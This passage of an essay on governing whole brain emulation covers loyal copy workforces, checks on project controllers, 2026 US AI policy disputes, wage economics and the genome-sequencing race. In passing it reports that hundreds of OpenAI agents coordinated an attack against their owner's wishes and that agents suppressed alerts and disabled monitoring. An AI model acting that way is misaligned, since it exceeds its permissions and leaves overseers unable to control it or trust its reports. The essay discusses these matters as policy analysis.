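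The cases are more useful for testing particular claims. Aschenbrenner doubts that companies can protect their models, and Anthropic's decision to delay a model until its security improved gives his doubt some support. Fuchs's spying gives reason to doubt that a government would do much better against a patient spy. Aschenbrenner also argues that a merged project could use part of its lead for safety. That is possible, but the United States in 1945 had a longer lead than any AI company has today and used little of it for safety. Anthropic, with a lead of a few months at most, gave up six weeks on one training run. A law or treaty that required a pause at set points, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would be more dependable than the good sense of whoever is ahead.

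None of the race models covers harm to the emulation itself. Even bitter rivals in those models take some care, because a disaster would hurt them too. But if a builder starts an emulation too early and it suffers, the harm falls on the emulation. The builder may lose nothing, and may even learn something useful, whether or not it has rivals.

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its civilian successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to find out how long it stayed in the body. Almost none of the patients knew what they were being given. The doctors wanted to protect the project's workers, and in that sense they were taking care. A company that tested drugs on a copy to spare living patients could make the same excuse.

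## Who could check the controller

A ruler or chief executive who plans something terrible normally needs the help of people who could refuse, resign or call a reporter. Emulations could remove that obstacle, because a controller who found one capable and obedient volunteer could put copies of that person into every important post.

### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asked when copies would put their group before themselves. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for aims they all share.

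A superorganism of emulations would be very productive. People work far better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. An operator could save an emulation's state at its best moment, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. The operator could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, use the best one as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would accept this treatment, whereas an emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape it.

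Some people might already accept deletion, and a controller would need only one suitable person. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers whether a traveller survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. Somebody who believes the traveller survives might think that being deleted and replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening's drinking. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. The survey is only indirect evidence, because it asked about a traveller's successor and not about a sibling copy who lives on instead.

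To find that person, the controller could put copies of each candidate through staged situations and examine the running software for signs of disloyalty. Experience would gradually change even a loyal copy, so the operator would replace it after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state. This would also remove any guard who had begun to have doubts.

Shulman expects competition to spread superorganisms. Owners would keep copying emulations until an emulation's wage fell to the cost of its hardware, and then even a modest productivity advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for computers. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them. Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Suppose a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90%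 chance of death, while a superorganism could treat the loss as routine deletion and rebuild its numbers with captured hardware.

A government could copy one emulation's saved state billions of times to staff its army, police and civil service, and perhaps assign a copy to watch every other resident. Shulman points out that it could use this power to enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, or to make a totalitarian state permanent. The copies would obey in either case, so the outcome would depend on who chose the saved state and what orders the copies received.

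The same loyalty could help rival states trust each other. Arms treaties often fail because neither side will let the other's inspectors into its secret sites. Shulman imagines inspection teams that include copies from every party to the treaty. The teams could send out only short, public messages, and each member would have an independent way to raise the alarm. After an inspection, the operator would return the team to its earlier saved state so that nobody could take military secrets home. Enough such agreements could produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority able to solve the world's largest coordination problems. Shulman thinks that might prevent ruinous competition between emulations, but a singleton with bad values would also be a catastrophe.

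### Hanson's reply

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson objected that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Parts of one brain share values closely, and members of a team or firm share them fairly well, but species and nations do so much less. If sharing values were easy and very useful, evolution and history should have produced more of it on a large scale. Even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly. Values may also be mixed up with everything else a mind has learned, rather than stored in a small file that an operator can check, so finding and removing differences would take a lot of work.

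Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An operator who resets every copy to a single template would have to choose the one that is best on average, which might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also thinks that evolution has already made humans about as loyal to their teams as they can be without losing something else, such as mental agility.

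Hanson's alternative is property rights, contracts and trade. Before copying, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Farmers have long lived with a similar threat of starvation, and society did not need to make them devoted members of a hive. Hanson conceded that all the workers in one trade might be copies of the same highly trained emulation, which would help them coordinate a little better. But he saw "no coordinate-by-values free lunch" that would extend this to a whole civilisation.

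Hanson's reply is convincing about an economy, where an owner who gives up innovation for loyalty will lose business to one who doesn't. It is less reassuring about a dictator's security forces. Guarding a building, reading intercepted messages and operating weapons are fairly standard jobs, and a dictator might gladly accept mediocre work from people who would never mutiny. Contracts and property rights also depend on courts, which a controller with an obedient army could ignore.

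A uniform workforce would be risky for the controller too. Shulman's copies are loyal to the aims they share, which may not be the owner's. If the template had a hidden scruple, every copy would have it, and they might all refuse the same order at once. An enemy who learned how to deceive one guard could deceive the rest the same way, and after a reset the guards would not remember the trick. The case of Ruth's copies seemed to justify refusing a reset, and a legal right to do so would make the method much harder to use, provided somebody could enforce it.

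### What a loyal workforce would cost

At djbinder's lower estimate of $20,000 an hour per copy, running a thousand copies all year would cost about $175 billion and occupy roughly half of the world's AI chips in 2026. At the higher estimate of $80,000, it would cost $700 billion.

The United States, which spends around a trillion dollars a year on defence, could pay $175 billion, and so could China. Few companies could pay that much, which is more than two and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate. The copies would also be a very bad bargain. Even at five times human speed, a thousand copies would do the work of about 5,000 people, and they would cost 350 times the $500 million a dictator would pay for 5,000 human guards at $100,000 each.

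Cheaper computing would change this quickly:

| Fall in running costs | A thousand copies for a year | Ten million copies for a year | Who could afford the thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $175 billion | $1,750 trillion | The richest states |
| 100-fold | $1.75 billion | $17.5 trillion | Most states and many large companies |
| 10,000-fold | $17.5 million | $175 billion | Thousands of wealthy individuals |

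Ten million copies could give every resident of a country the size of Portugal a personal watcher. At present prices, they would cost many times the world's annual output.

If the price of computing halved every two years, copies would become as cheap as human guards in about 17 years, around 2043. Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s. On those assumptions, cost would offer no protection, because a loyal workforce would be affordable as soon as anyone could make one. The fear is therefore weak for an emulation built in the next few years and much stronger for one built twenty years from now, which adds to Eckersley and Sandberg's case for an early arrival.

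Strong AI would probably offer a cheaper workforce first, but that workforce might not be loyal. About 700 OpenAI agents joined the Hugging Face attack, and they coordinated well with one another against their owner's wishes.

### Decisions that one person can make

A controller may not need a loyal army if the rules already let one person decide. In the United States, the president alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares this with the position of Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic, who can each decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Both arrangements depend heavily on one person's judgement, but the comparison is loose, as Gibbons recognises. A missile kills within half an hour, while harm from a model comes later, when other people misuse it.

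Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to polling that Gibbons cites. Members of Congress have proposed bills to limit that authority for a first strike, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. These are arguments for requiring a second person's approval, whoever owns the project, because moving an AI laboratory from a company to the White House would replace one lone decision-maker with another.

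A law could require a second person, appointed by somebody other than the controller, to approve each new copy of an emulation. The delay would do little harm, because nobody has to copy an emulation or release a model within minutes. The usual defence of giving a president sole authority, that there might be only minutes to answer an attack, doesn't apply here.

Outside checks on a company and on a state overlap less than one might expect:

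| Check | On a company | On a state project that operates openly |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Customers, victims and governments can sue | Citizens can challenge official acts, but judges often defer on national security |
| Legislature | Can regulate, tax or ban the work | Can also cut off the money |
| Elections | Affect the company only through the government | Can replace the people in charge |
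| Regulators | Have no stake in the company's success | Often answer to the same leader as the project |
| Board | Can dismiss the chief executive, unless a founder controls the votes | Usually absent, unless a law creates one |
| Investors | Can withdraw money, but may dislike delay | Absent |
| Staff | Can speak out or join a rival | Can resign or complain to an inspector |
| Press | Can report, but has no general right to documents | Can request documents by law |

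A government can check a company through its police, tax inspectors and judges. Only its own voters and courts, and other countries, can check a national government. This gives private control a large advantage if the government works properly, but none if the government is the main danger. A project owned by one billionaire has fewer checks than either, since it has no voters or outside investors. In a joint project between countries, the other members' votes are an additional check if the treaty gives them any force.

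### The American record in 2026

Several of these checks were tested in 2026. Early that year, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon named the company a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology, and the dispute went to two federal courts, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. If the state had built the models itself, no private supplier could have tried to restrain it. Hadshar and Davidson worry about merging projects partly because a merger would prevent such refusals.

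However, nobody had elected Anthropic to set limits on the armed forces. In *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei predicts, the company must leave the final decision to Congress and the president. Otherwise, he argued, the government will either destroy the company or remove Amodei. Gruber (2026), who quoted the passage on the blog Daring Fireball, complained that Congress was absent from the affair. Its absence is a serious gap in the argument for public control, because a president who acts without Congress is also one person deciding alone.

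In April Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model was extremely good at finding flaws in software. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models and expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, a related model that was publicly available. The measure ended access for everyone, although the Brennan Center (2026) described it as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

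At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the administration allowed a general release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics, reached almost the same conclusion in June. CNBC then reported that officials were also choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves private releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*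 (2026).

These events show that a government can stop a leading AI company within days, which should somewhat reassure anyone who fears that a laboratory could outgrow the state, at least for now. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system arbitrary and suspected that officials were punishing a company they disliked. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether the action was legitimate or a punishment.

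Courts were a weaker check than some lawyers expected. A writer for Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully create a permit system without a statute, and that judges would quickly stop one. The administration never announced one. It used export controls against one company and made a request to the next, and when a company agrees to a request, a judge has no order to strike down. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who can block a laboratory's revenue can demand other concessions too. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who secretly names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a model before an election, and leaves out the Democrats. If the model were a brain emulation, the favoured party might gain the equivalent of a thousand campaign workers who don't get tired.

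### Sixty pages that nobody may read

The administration finished its AI framework by the start of August but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

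*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. It also asked for records that identify the framework's legal authority. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House's cyber office still declined to produce the key documents.

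Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that the office found and withheld in full. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. To withhold it, the government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other statutes protect and privileged internal papers. The public therefore cannot read the rules for testing the most powerful models or learn which law they are based on.

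It also has less information about the models. In June the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). There may be good reasons to hide the details of a hacking test, but it is harder to see why the conditions for releasing a commercial product should be secret, when the companies that must meet them presumably know what they are.

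The Center for American Progress wants Congress to hold hearings and pass a law under which a president could temporarily restrict an AI model. The president would have to disclose the decision, courts could review it and Congress could override it. An emulation law could copy this design but require court review before any irreversible step, because a judge could restore a company's product after a few weeks but could not restore an emulated person whom officials had deleted.

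### What the states can do

State governments were more active than Congress. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community at large, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). At least eight other states had already sued over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. Florida named Altman personally as a defendant (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). A chief executive may take a personal lawsuit more seriously than a fine that shareholders pay.

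Part of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI, which had reported that its own agents suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Lawsuits like this one depend on disclosure, but a company that expects its disclosures to be used against it has a reason to disclose less, which makes voluntary reports an unreliable basis for oversight.

Three states have laws requiring some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes, so the publicity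 will probably matter more than the fine. Illinois goes furthest by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An emulation builder could easily escape these laws, because it might have no revenue for years and would be running a copied brain instead of training a large model. Congress could also override the states. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed an attempt to do so through a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

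### If the project is secret

Most of these checks would fail against a classified federal project. States generally cannot regulate the federal government, so the three new laws would not apply. The project would have no investors or customers to sue it. Journalists could request documents, but a government that can withhold all 60 pages about a voluntary framework can also withhold everything about a secret laboratory.

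Courts can act only if somebody can prove an injury. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and others who brought it couldn't show that the government had monitored them. That June, Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked details of several secret programmes, one of which collected Americans' phone records in bulk. About two years later an appeals court ruled that programme unlawful and Congress ended it, but only after an insider had broken the law to reveal it. A workforce of copies, chosen for loyalty and reset every week, would be very unlikely to include anyone who would leak such a secret.

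Human staff are not a strong check either. According to Common Dreams, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on ethical grounds. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he left. They may have thought the work was justified, but secrecy also made it hard for any who had doubts to find out whether others shared them.

Congress would still control funding, though it has not always used that power. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about a plant in Washington State. The secretary of war told him it was secret, and Truman dropped the matter. He learned the full story only after he became president. Today a thousand emulations would be hard to hide in the accounts because they would cost more than the US intelligence budget of roughly $100 billion. But a single emulation, at $175 million a year, would be easy to hide, and so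 would a thousand once computing became a hundred times cheaper.

Elections would still be a check, because a new president would take over the project and could open its files. That works only if the staff obey the office rather than the person who held it. An outgoing president whose guards were all copies of one devoted friend might refuse to leave office. The law could reduce this danger by limiting how many armed or supervisory posts copies of any one person may hold. A plotter would then still have to win over many different minds.

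The checks most likely to survive are those that Congress designs for secrecy from the start, such as an inspector general or Hastings-Woodhouse's safety board with cleared members and a legal veto. Shulman's treaty inspectors suggest another check. The governing party and the opposition could each choose a trusted volunteer, and copies of both could inspect the project together. The copies would then send one of a few agreed messages, such as "within the law" or "outside the law", and return to their earlier saved states, so neither could leak a secret. They would have to accept losing a week of their lives each time. At $20,000 an hour per copy, a 40-hour visit by two copies would cost $1.6 million. The inspectors would need to run on computers that the project didn't control, or its operators could alter or deceive them.

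## Who would receive the benefits

Courts and inspectors might stop a project from abusing its emulations, but they would not decide who gets rich from them. Robin Hanson gives the fullest account of how emulations would change people's incomes. In his account, wages collapse while total wealth grows, and most of the growth goes to people who own computers and other capital.

### One lawyer, many copies

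Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more copies of her exist, and someone who offers to pay for one. The copy would have none of her possessions and would need its own job, so she asks whether it could earn enough for a life worth living. If so, she agrees, even if the copy has to start by paying off a loan for its computer. She keeps accepting such offers until a new copy could only just get by. Most lawyers might refuse, but a few who accept are enough to bring down everyone's fees, unless they conspire to keep fees high.

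Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation) extends the idea to a whole economy. The economist Bryan Caplan, who criticised the book for Econlib (2016), quotes Hanson's forecast that ordinary people would mostly enjoy a comfortable retirement on their investments. In another passage quoted on Econlib, Hanson predicts that wages would fall "to near the full cost of the computer hardware" that runs an emulation.

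Invented numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose 1,000 human lawyers are at work at any moment for $100 an hour each, and a copy costs $20 an hour to run, including its loan. Djbinder's estimate of $4,000–16,000 per hour of experience would first have to fall 200- to 800-fold. The first copy brings in $80 an hour more than it costs, so somebody will pay for a second. Each extra copy lowers the fee a little, and copying stops being profitable only when the fee reaches $20. Suppose clients would then hire 8,000 lawyers, demand rises linearly as the fee falls, and the human lawyers all keep working.

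A project that owned every copy would stop making copies sooner. Its profit is the number of copies multiplied by the gap between the fee and $20. That gap falls to zero at 7,000 copies, and the profit is highest at half that number, 3,500.

| Each hour | No copies | One project owns all copies | Anyone may make copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $100 | $60 | $20 |
| Copies at work | 0 | 3,500 | 7,000 |
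| Human lawyers lose | – | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Project's profit | – | $140,000 | $0 |
| Clients gain | – | $110,000 | $360,000 |
| Net gain | – | $210,000 | $280,000 |

Clients gain because they pay less for the work they already bought and can afford more of it. In both cases the winners gain more than the lawyers lose, which is why Hanson thinks emulations could make almost everyone better off. But somebody would have to compensate the lawyers, and who wins depends heavily on who is allowed to make copies.

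The free-for-all prevents owners from making unusual profits only if computers are plentiful. If there were only enough chips for 3,500 copies, the fee would stay at $60 and the chips' owners would receive the $140,000. The emulated lawyer could also act like the monopolist. Hanson expects some families of copies to control their price by deciding together how many more to make. Giving emulated people control over their own copying would therefore protect them but not necessarily spread the gains.

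The first volunteers might benefit most. They would have more experience than later ones and a proven record, so billions of copies of a few dozen people could fill almost every kind of job. Cheaper computers would increase this advantage, and Hanson concludes that delaying the technology would make the outcome less equal. Eckersley and Sandberg also preferred an early arrival, but for safety reasons.

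### Whether people could live on their investments

The comfortable retirement Hanson described requires people to own something other than their ability to work. In 1994 he assumed that most of them would hold a similar mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations. Many people have few savings, and they can't sell their future wages in advance. Hanson wanted financial markets to let them do so, but recognised that people might not use them and might later demand that politicians fix the mistake.

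Mechanize's *Life after work* argues that full automation would make even small holdings enough for a comfortable retirement, though people with almost nothing might still not have enough. Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate work, so it has an interest in reassuring people. The argument also depends on very fast growth. In *The Age of Em*, the economy doubles every month. If savings kept pace, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year. Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate, because planning rules, scarce materials and slow human tasks would limit growth. At 6% growth, the same savings would become $10,600, which would not replace a lawyer's income.

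In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replied that growth rates have jumped more than fiftyfold twice before, with the arrival of farming and then of industry. These precedents are a good reason not to rule out another large jump, but they are weak grounds for someone without savings to count on one.

Caplan also doubts that the emulations would let people keep their investments. If emulations lived through thousands of years in one human year, even a 0.5% chance per generation that they seized everything would mean a risk of about 40% a year. The objection is much weaker at the speeds that now seem possible. At five times human speed, a human year is about a fifth of a generation, so Caplan's assumption gives a risk of 0.1% a year, or 10% over a century. Hanson thinks emulations would hesitate to rob people because both groups would rely on the same banks, courts and laws. In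 1994 he therefore wanted emulations to live and trade among ordinary people, and warned that treating them as property might provoke a revolt. But Shulman, in the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky published, observed that most genocides of the past century involved murdering an unusually prosperous minority and seizing its property.

Caplan doesn't expect a revolt, because he thinks owners would copy the most docile people they could find and use them as slaves. Hanson answered that slaves and docile workers are not especially productive in modern jobs, and that the first people scanned would have to agree to die, so they would expect decent treatment. They also disagreed about how much of the book would be wrong if Caplan were right. Caplan checked five random pages and scored them 80% wrong, while Hanson counted 63%. The dispute matters less than it seems for the distribution of income,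 because once competition has pushed wages down to running costs, a free emulation has little more to spend than a slave. Freedom would still greatly affect how the emulation lives and whether it can bargain while its skills are scarce.

Strong AI could cause the same changes first. Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that when machines need people to run them, extra machines raise wages because each worker has more equipment. This effect weakens if owners can buy workers as easily as machines. According to Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, wages could crash if AI workers multiplied much faster than railways and other equipment that is slow to build. Customers might still pay extra for things that people make, but Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives several reasons to doubt that this would keep labour's share of income high.

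Wages need not fall immediately. In the growth model of Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first raise wages, because they do only the few jobs that suit them best and make everyone else more productive. Wages can fall later, once machines do most jobs. Early emulations, costing thousands of dollars an hour, would belong to the first stage. If an AI could do the emulated lawyer's work for $5 an hour, the lawyer could not charge $20, so AI companies and chip owners would already have taken most of the gains.

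### Whether the first project would sell its emulations

A project with the only emulations could rent them out or keep them for itself. Hanson and Shulman disagreed about which it would do in the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate. Hanson expected the leading project to be about a year ahead, and thought it would start selling once a copy cost much less than the wages of some profession. Selling would risk leaks, and regulators and customers might take years to accept the product, but he thought the revenue "would likely be irresistible".

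Shulman thought the project would gain more by using its copies to improve its emulations. Once copying one of its engineers costs less than hiring a new one, it can do this by adding computers instead of staff. The amount of research it does each year equals its hardware multiplied by the number of researchers each unit can run. That research makes the emulations more efficient, so the same hardware can run more researchers. If efficiency rose in proportion to all the research done so far, both would double at a steady rate, and ten times the hardware would make them double ten times as fast. If efficiency rose much more slowly, progress would fade.

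The project could pay for hardware without giving outsiders access to the emulations. Shulman suggested that very fast copies could write songs, books and computer games, which an existing company would sell online without saying who had made them. Selling the emulations themselves would let rivals copy them, and the project would lose its monopoly.

Hanson objected that a project that uses its own copies gives up the money it could earn by renting them out. In the lawyer example, keeping a copy that costs $20 to run but could earn $60 from a client really costs the project $60. He is right if chips are scarce. But a monopolist with spare chips could rent out 3,500 copies, the number that maximises its profit, and run more for its own research at $20 each. A rival that had to rent copies would pay $60 each. Shulman's advantage therefore exists only while the project has a monopoly and enough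 computing power.

The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow enough to catch up. Shulman replied that lenders would have to trust the courts to get their money back, and that the courts might have no power over a project that was far enough ahead. AI companies now do some of what each of them predicted, since they rent out their models and also use them for their own research.

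If a government nationalised the project first, as Shulman expected, it could supply much of the country's computing power, perhaps enough for millions of copies. The gains might go to citizens or stay with their rulers. A ruler who no longer needs citizens' work or taxes has less of a selfish reason to look after them, so public ownership alone would not ensure that citizens share the benefits.

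### The race to read the human genome

Nobody can test these forecasts on emulations, but a public project and a private company once raced to produce another expensive file of human biological data, the human genome sequence. The public Human Genome Project started in 1990 with a budget of $3 billion and planned to read the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories should put new sequences online within 24 hours. They also pledged not to seek patents, according to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*.

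*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces daily release to biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans* and shared data early to catch mistakes and coordinate their work. Daily release conflicted with policies on publicly funded research in Germany, Japan and France. It prevailed partly because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing and could require it.

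In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter launched Celera, a company that promised to finish sequencing the human genome in three years and sell access to its database. Celera planned to release data every three months. When the public project complained, Venter answered that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", as quoted in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

Within months, the public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001. Mark Guyer, an NIH official, admitted in Time's *Racing to Map Our DNA* that "it would not have happened had it not been for the Celera announcement". The project later brought the draft forward again, to spring 2000. Better sequencing machines also helped, according to Robert Waterston, one of the project's leaders, in Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*. Another leader, Francis Collins,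 pointed to economies of scale found in a three-year pilot, according to The Scientist's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*.

Celera and the public project both announced drafts of the human genome in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003. The race also improved what the public project offered, because its leaders had refused to release rough data until users told them it was often good enough. But Celera's speed is weak evidence that a company could have managed alone. *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, published by yourgenome, reports that critics argued Celera must have relied on the public project's data.

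### What Celera's ownership cost

Celera stopped sequencing in 2001, and the public project took until 2003 to cover everything in the company's draft. In the meantime, Celera used contracts to control how others used its data on some genes. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research but could not pass it on. Drug companies paid $5–15 million a year for access, and anyone with a commercial product had to negotiate a licence.

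In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the economist Williams (2010) used this gap to measure how ownership affects later research. She identified 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced at first and compared them with 2,851 that the public project sequenced in 2001, the year Celera disclosed its draft.

| | Celera's genes | Public project's genes |
|---|---|---|
| Average scientific papers, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
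| Share with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Share used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

This comparison probably exaggerates the harm. Public researchers had sought out genes with known medical importance, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. Williams therefore ran two more tests. In one, she followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they entered the public domain. In the other, she looked only at Celera's genes and compared the 1,047 that the public project reached in 2002 with the 635 it reached in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes the public project reached first, so this comparison is fairer. Researchers' output on the two groups later evened out, but knowledge about the second group stayed about a year behind, roughly the extra time Celera had held those genes.

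Williams puts the overall loss at 20–30% of later research and product development, though individual estimates range from about 12% to 45%. Some of this may not be a loss to science as a whole, because researchers may have switched to other genes. The study also doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera, whose arrival probably sped up the sequencing of the whole genome. Williams suggests that a government could have kept the faster sequencing and avoided the loss of later research by paying Celera a lump sum to release the data.

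### How far a brain scan resembles a genome

A genome and a brain scan are both expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Open release lets other researchers build on them, as Eon Systems did with public fly data. Celera's control lasted two years at most because a public rival was already repeating the work, but if a human scan costs billions and nobody repeats it, the owner could keep control for decades. Researchers could switch from one gene to another, but they would have no other human scan to switch to, so the loss might be larger than the one Williams found.

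Releasing an emulation openly would also help fewer people than releasing a human genome. A genome fits on a phone, but an emulation needs a data centre, so the free data would mainly benefit the states and companies that have one.

The most important difference is that an emulation, unlike a genome, could be run as a person. The public project combined DNA from several anonymous donors, while Venter later revealed that much of Celera's sequence was his own. His choice did little harm, but the head of an emulation project who chose himself as the donor could fill a workforce with his own copies. A published scan would also expose its donor, so daily release suits animal scans, tools and methods much better than human scans.

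### Ways to share the gains

Public money does not guarantee public access. When Venter worked at the NIH, before he founded Celera, its officials tried to patent gene fragments he had found. James Watson, who ran the NIH's genome project, called the idea "sheer lunacy", according to Time. The NIH eventually withdrew the applications, but by then Watson had lost his post. The Bermuda rules worked because funders made following them a condition of funding.

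American law normally gives the inventor's institution more freedom. Since 1980 the Bayh-Dole Act has let universities own and license inventions they make with federal money. The government may use these inventions without paying, and in some cases it can force the owner to license them to others, but no agency did so in the law's first 45 years. In September 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the government take half of what universities earn from such patents. That would raise money for taxpayers but wouldn't make the inventions cheaper to use. For emulation, requiring owners to license scanners and software to anyone at a modest price would do more to prevent a monopoly.

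Governments could tax a private project even if it took no public money. Hanson prefers taxing copies to banning them. In the lawyer example with free copying, a tax of $12 an hour on each copy would raise the fee to $32 and reduce the number of copies to 5,950. It would bring in $71,400 an hour, slightly more than the $68,000 that the human lawyers would still be losing, and clients would remain far better off than before. Hanson points out that, awkwardly, poor copies would be paying this tax to relatively rich humans. Governments would also have to work out who had lost income because of emulations, and he notes that they have often failed at such bargains.

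Recent proposals apply the same idea to AI. In May 2025 Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax" that might take 3% of AI companies' revenue each time someone used a model. Applied to Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, the tax would raise about $2 billion a year, or $6 for each American. It would pay for very little unless AI revenue grew enormously, but people would also need the money most in that case. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines.

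Public shareholdings would give taxpayers part of the profits directly. The Senate's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go furthest, by transferring half the equity of certain AI companies to a public fund. The government has already bought a much smaller stake in Intel. In the lawyer example, a half share of a monopoly project would earn the public $70,000 an hour. If anyone could make copies, the same shares would earn nothing, but clients would gain $250,000 more than under the monopoly. A government that depended on the dividends would have a reason to protect the monopoly, and would also be regulating a company it partly owned.

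A fund that held shares across the economy would avoid much of this conflict, and it would still gain if the profits went to chip makers instead of the first project. Alaska's Permanent Fund, for example, invests some of the state's oil income around the world and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. But a national fund would give nothing to people in other countries, whose wages would fall too. MacAskill's Intelsat-style project is unusual in reserving a tenth of its shares for all countries in good standing.

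A state that built the first emulation itself might have no profits to tax and no shares to sell. Its copies could work on medical research or in the security services, and neither use would be recorded as income. Legislators would have to share out the copies' working time instead of money, for example by reserving a fixed part of it for research whose results anyone may use.
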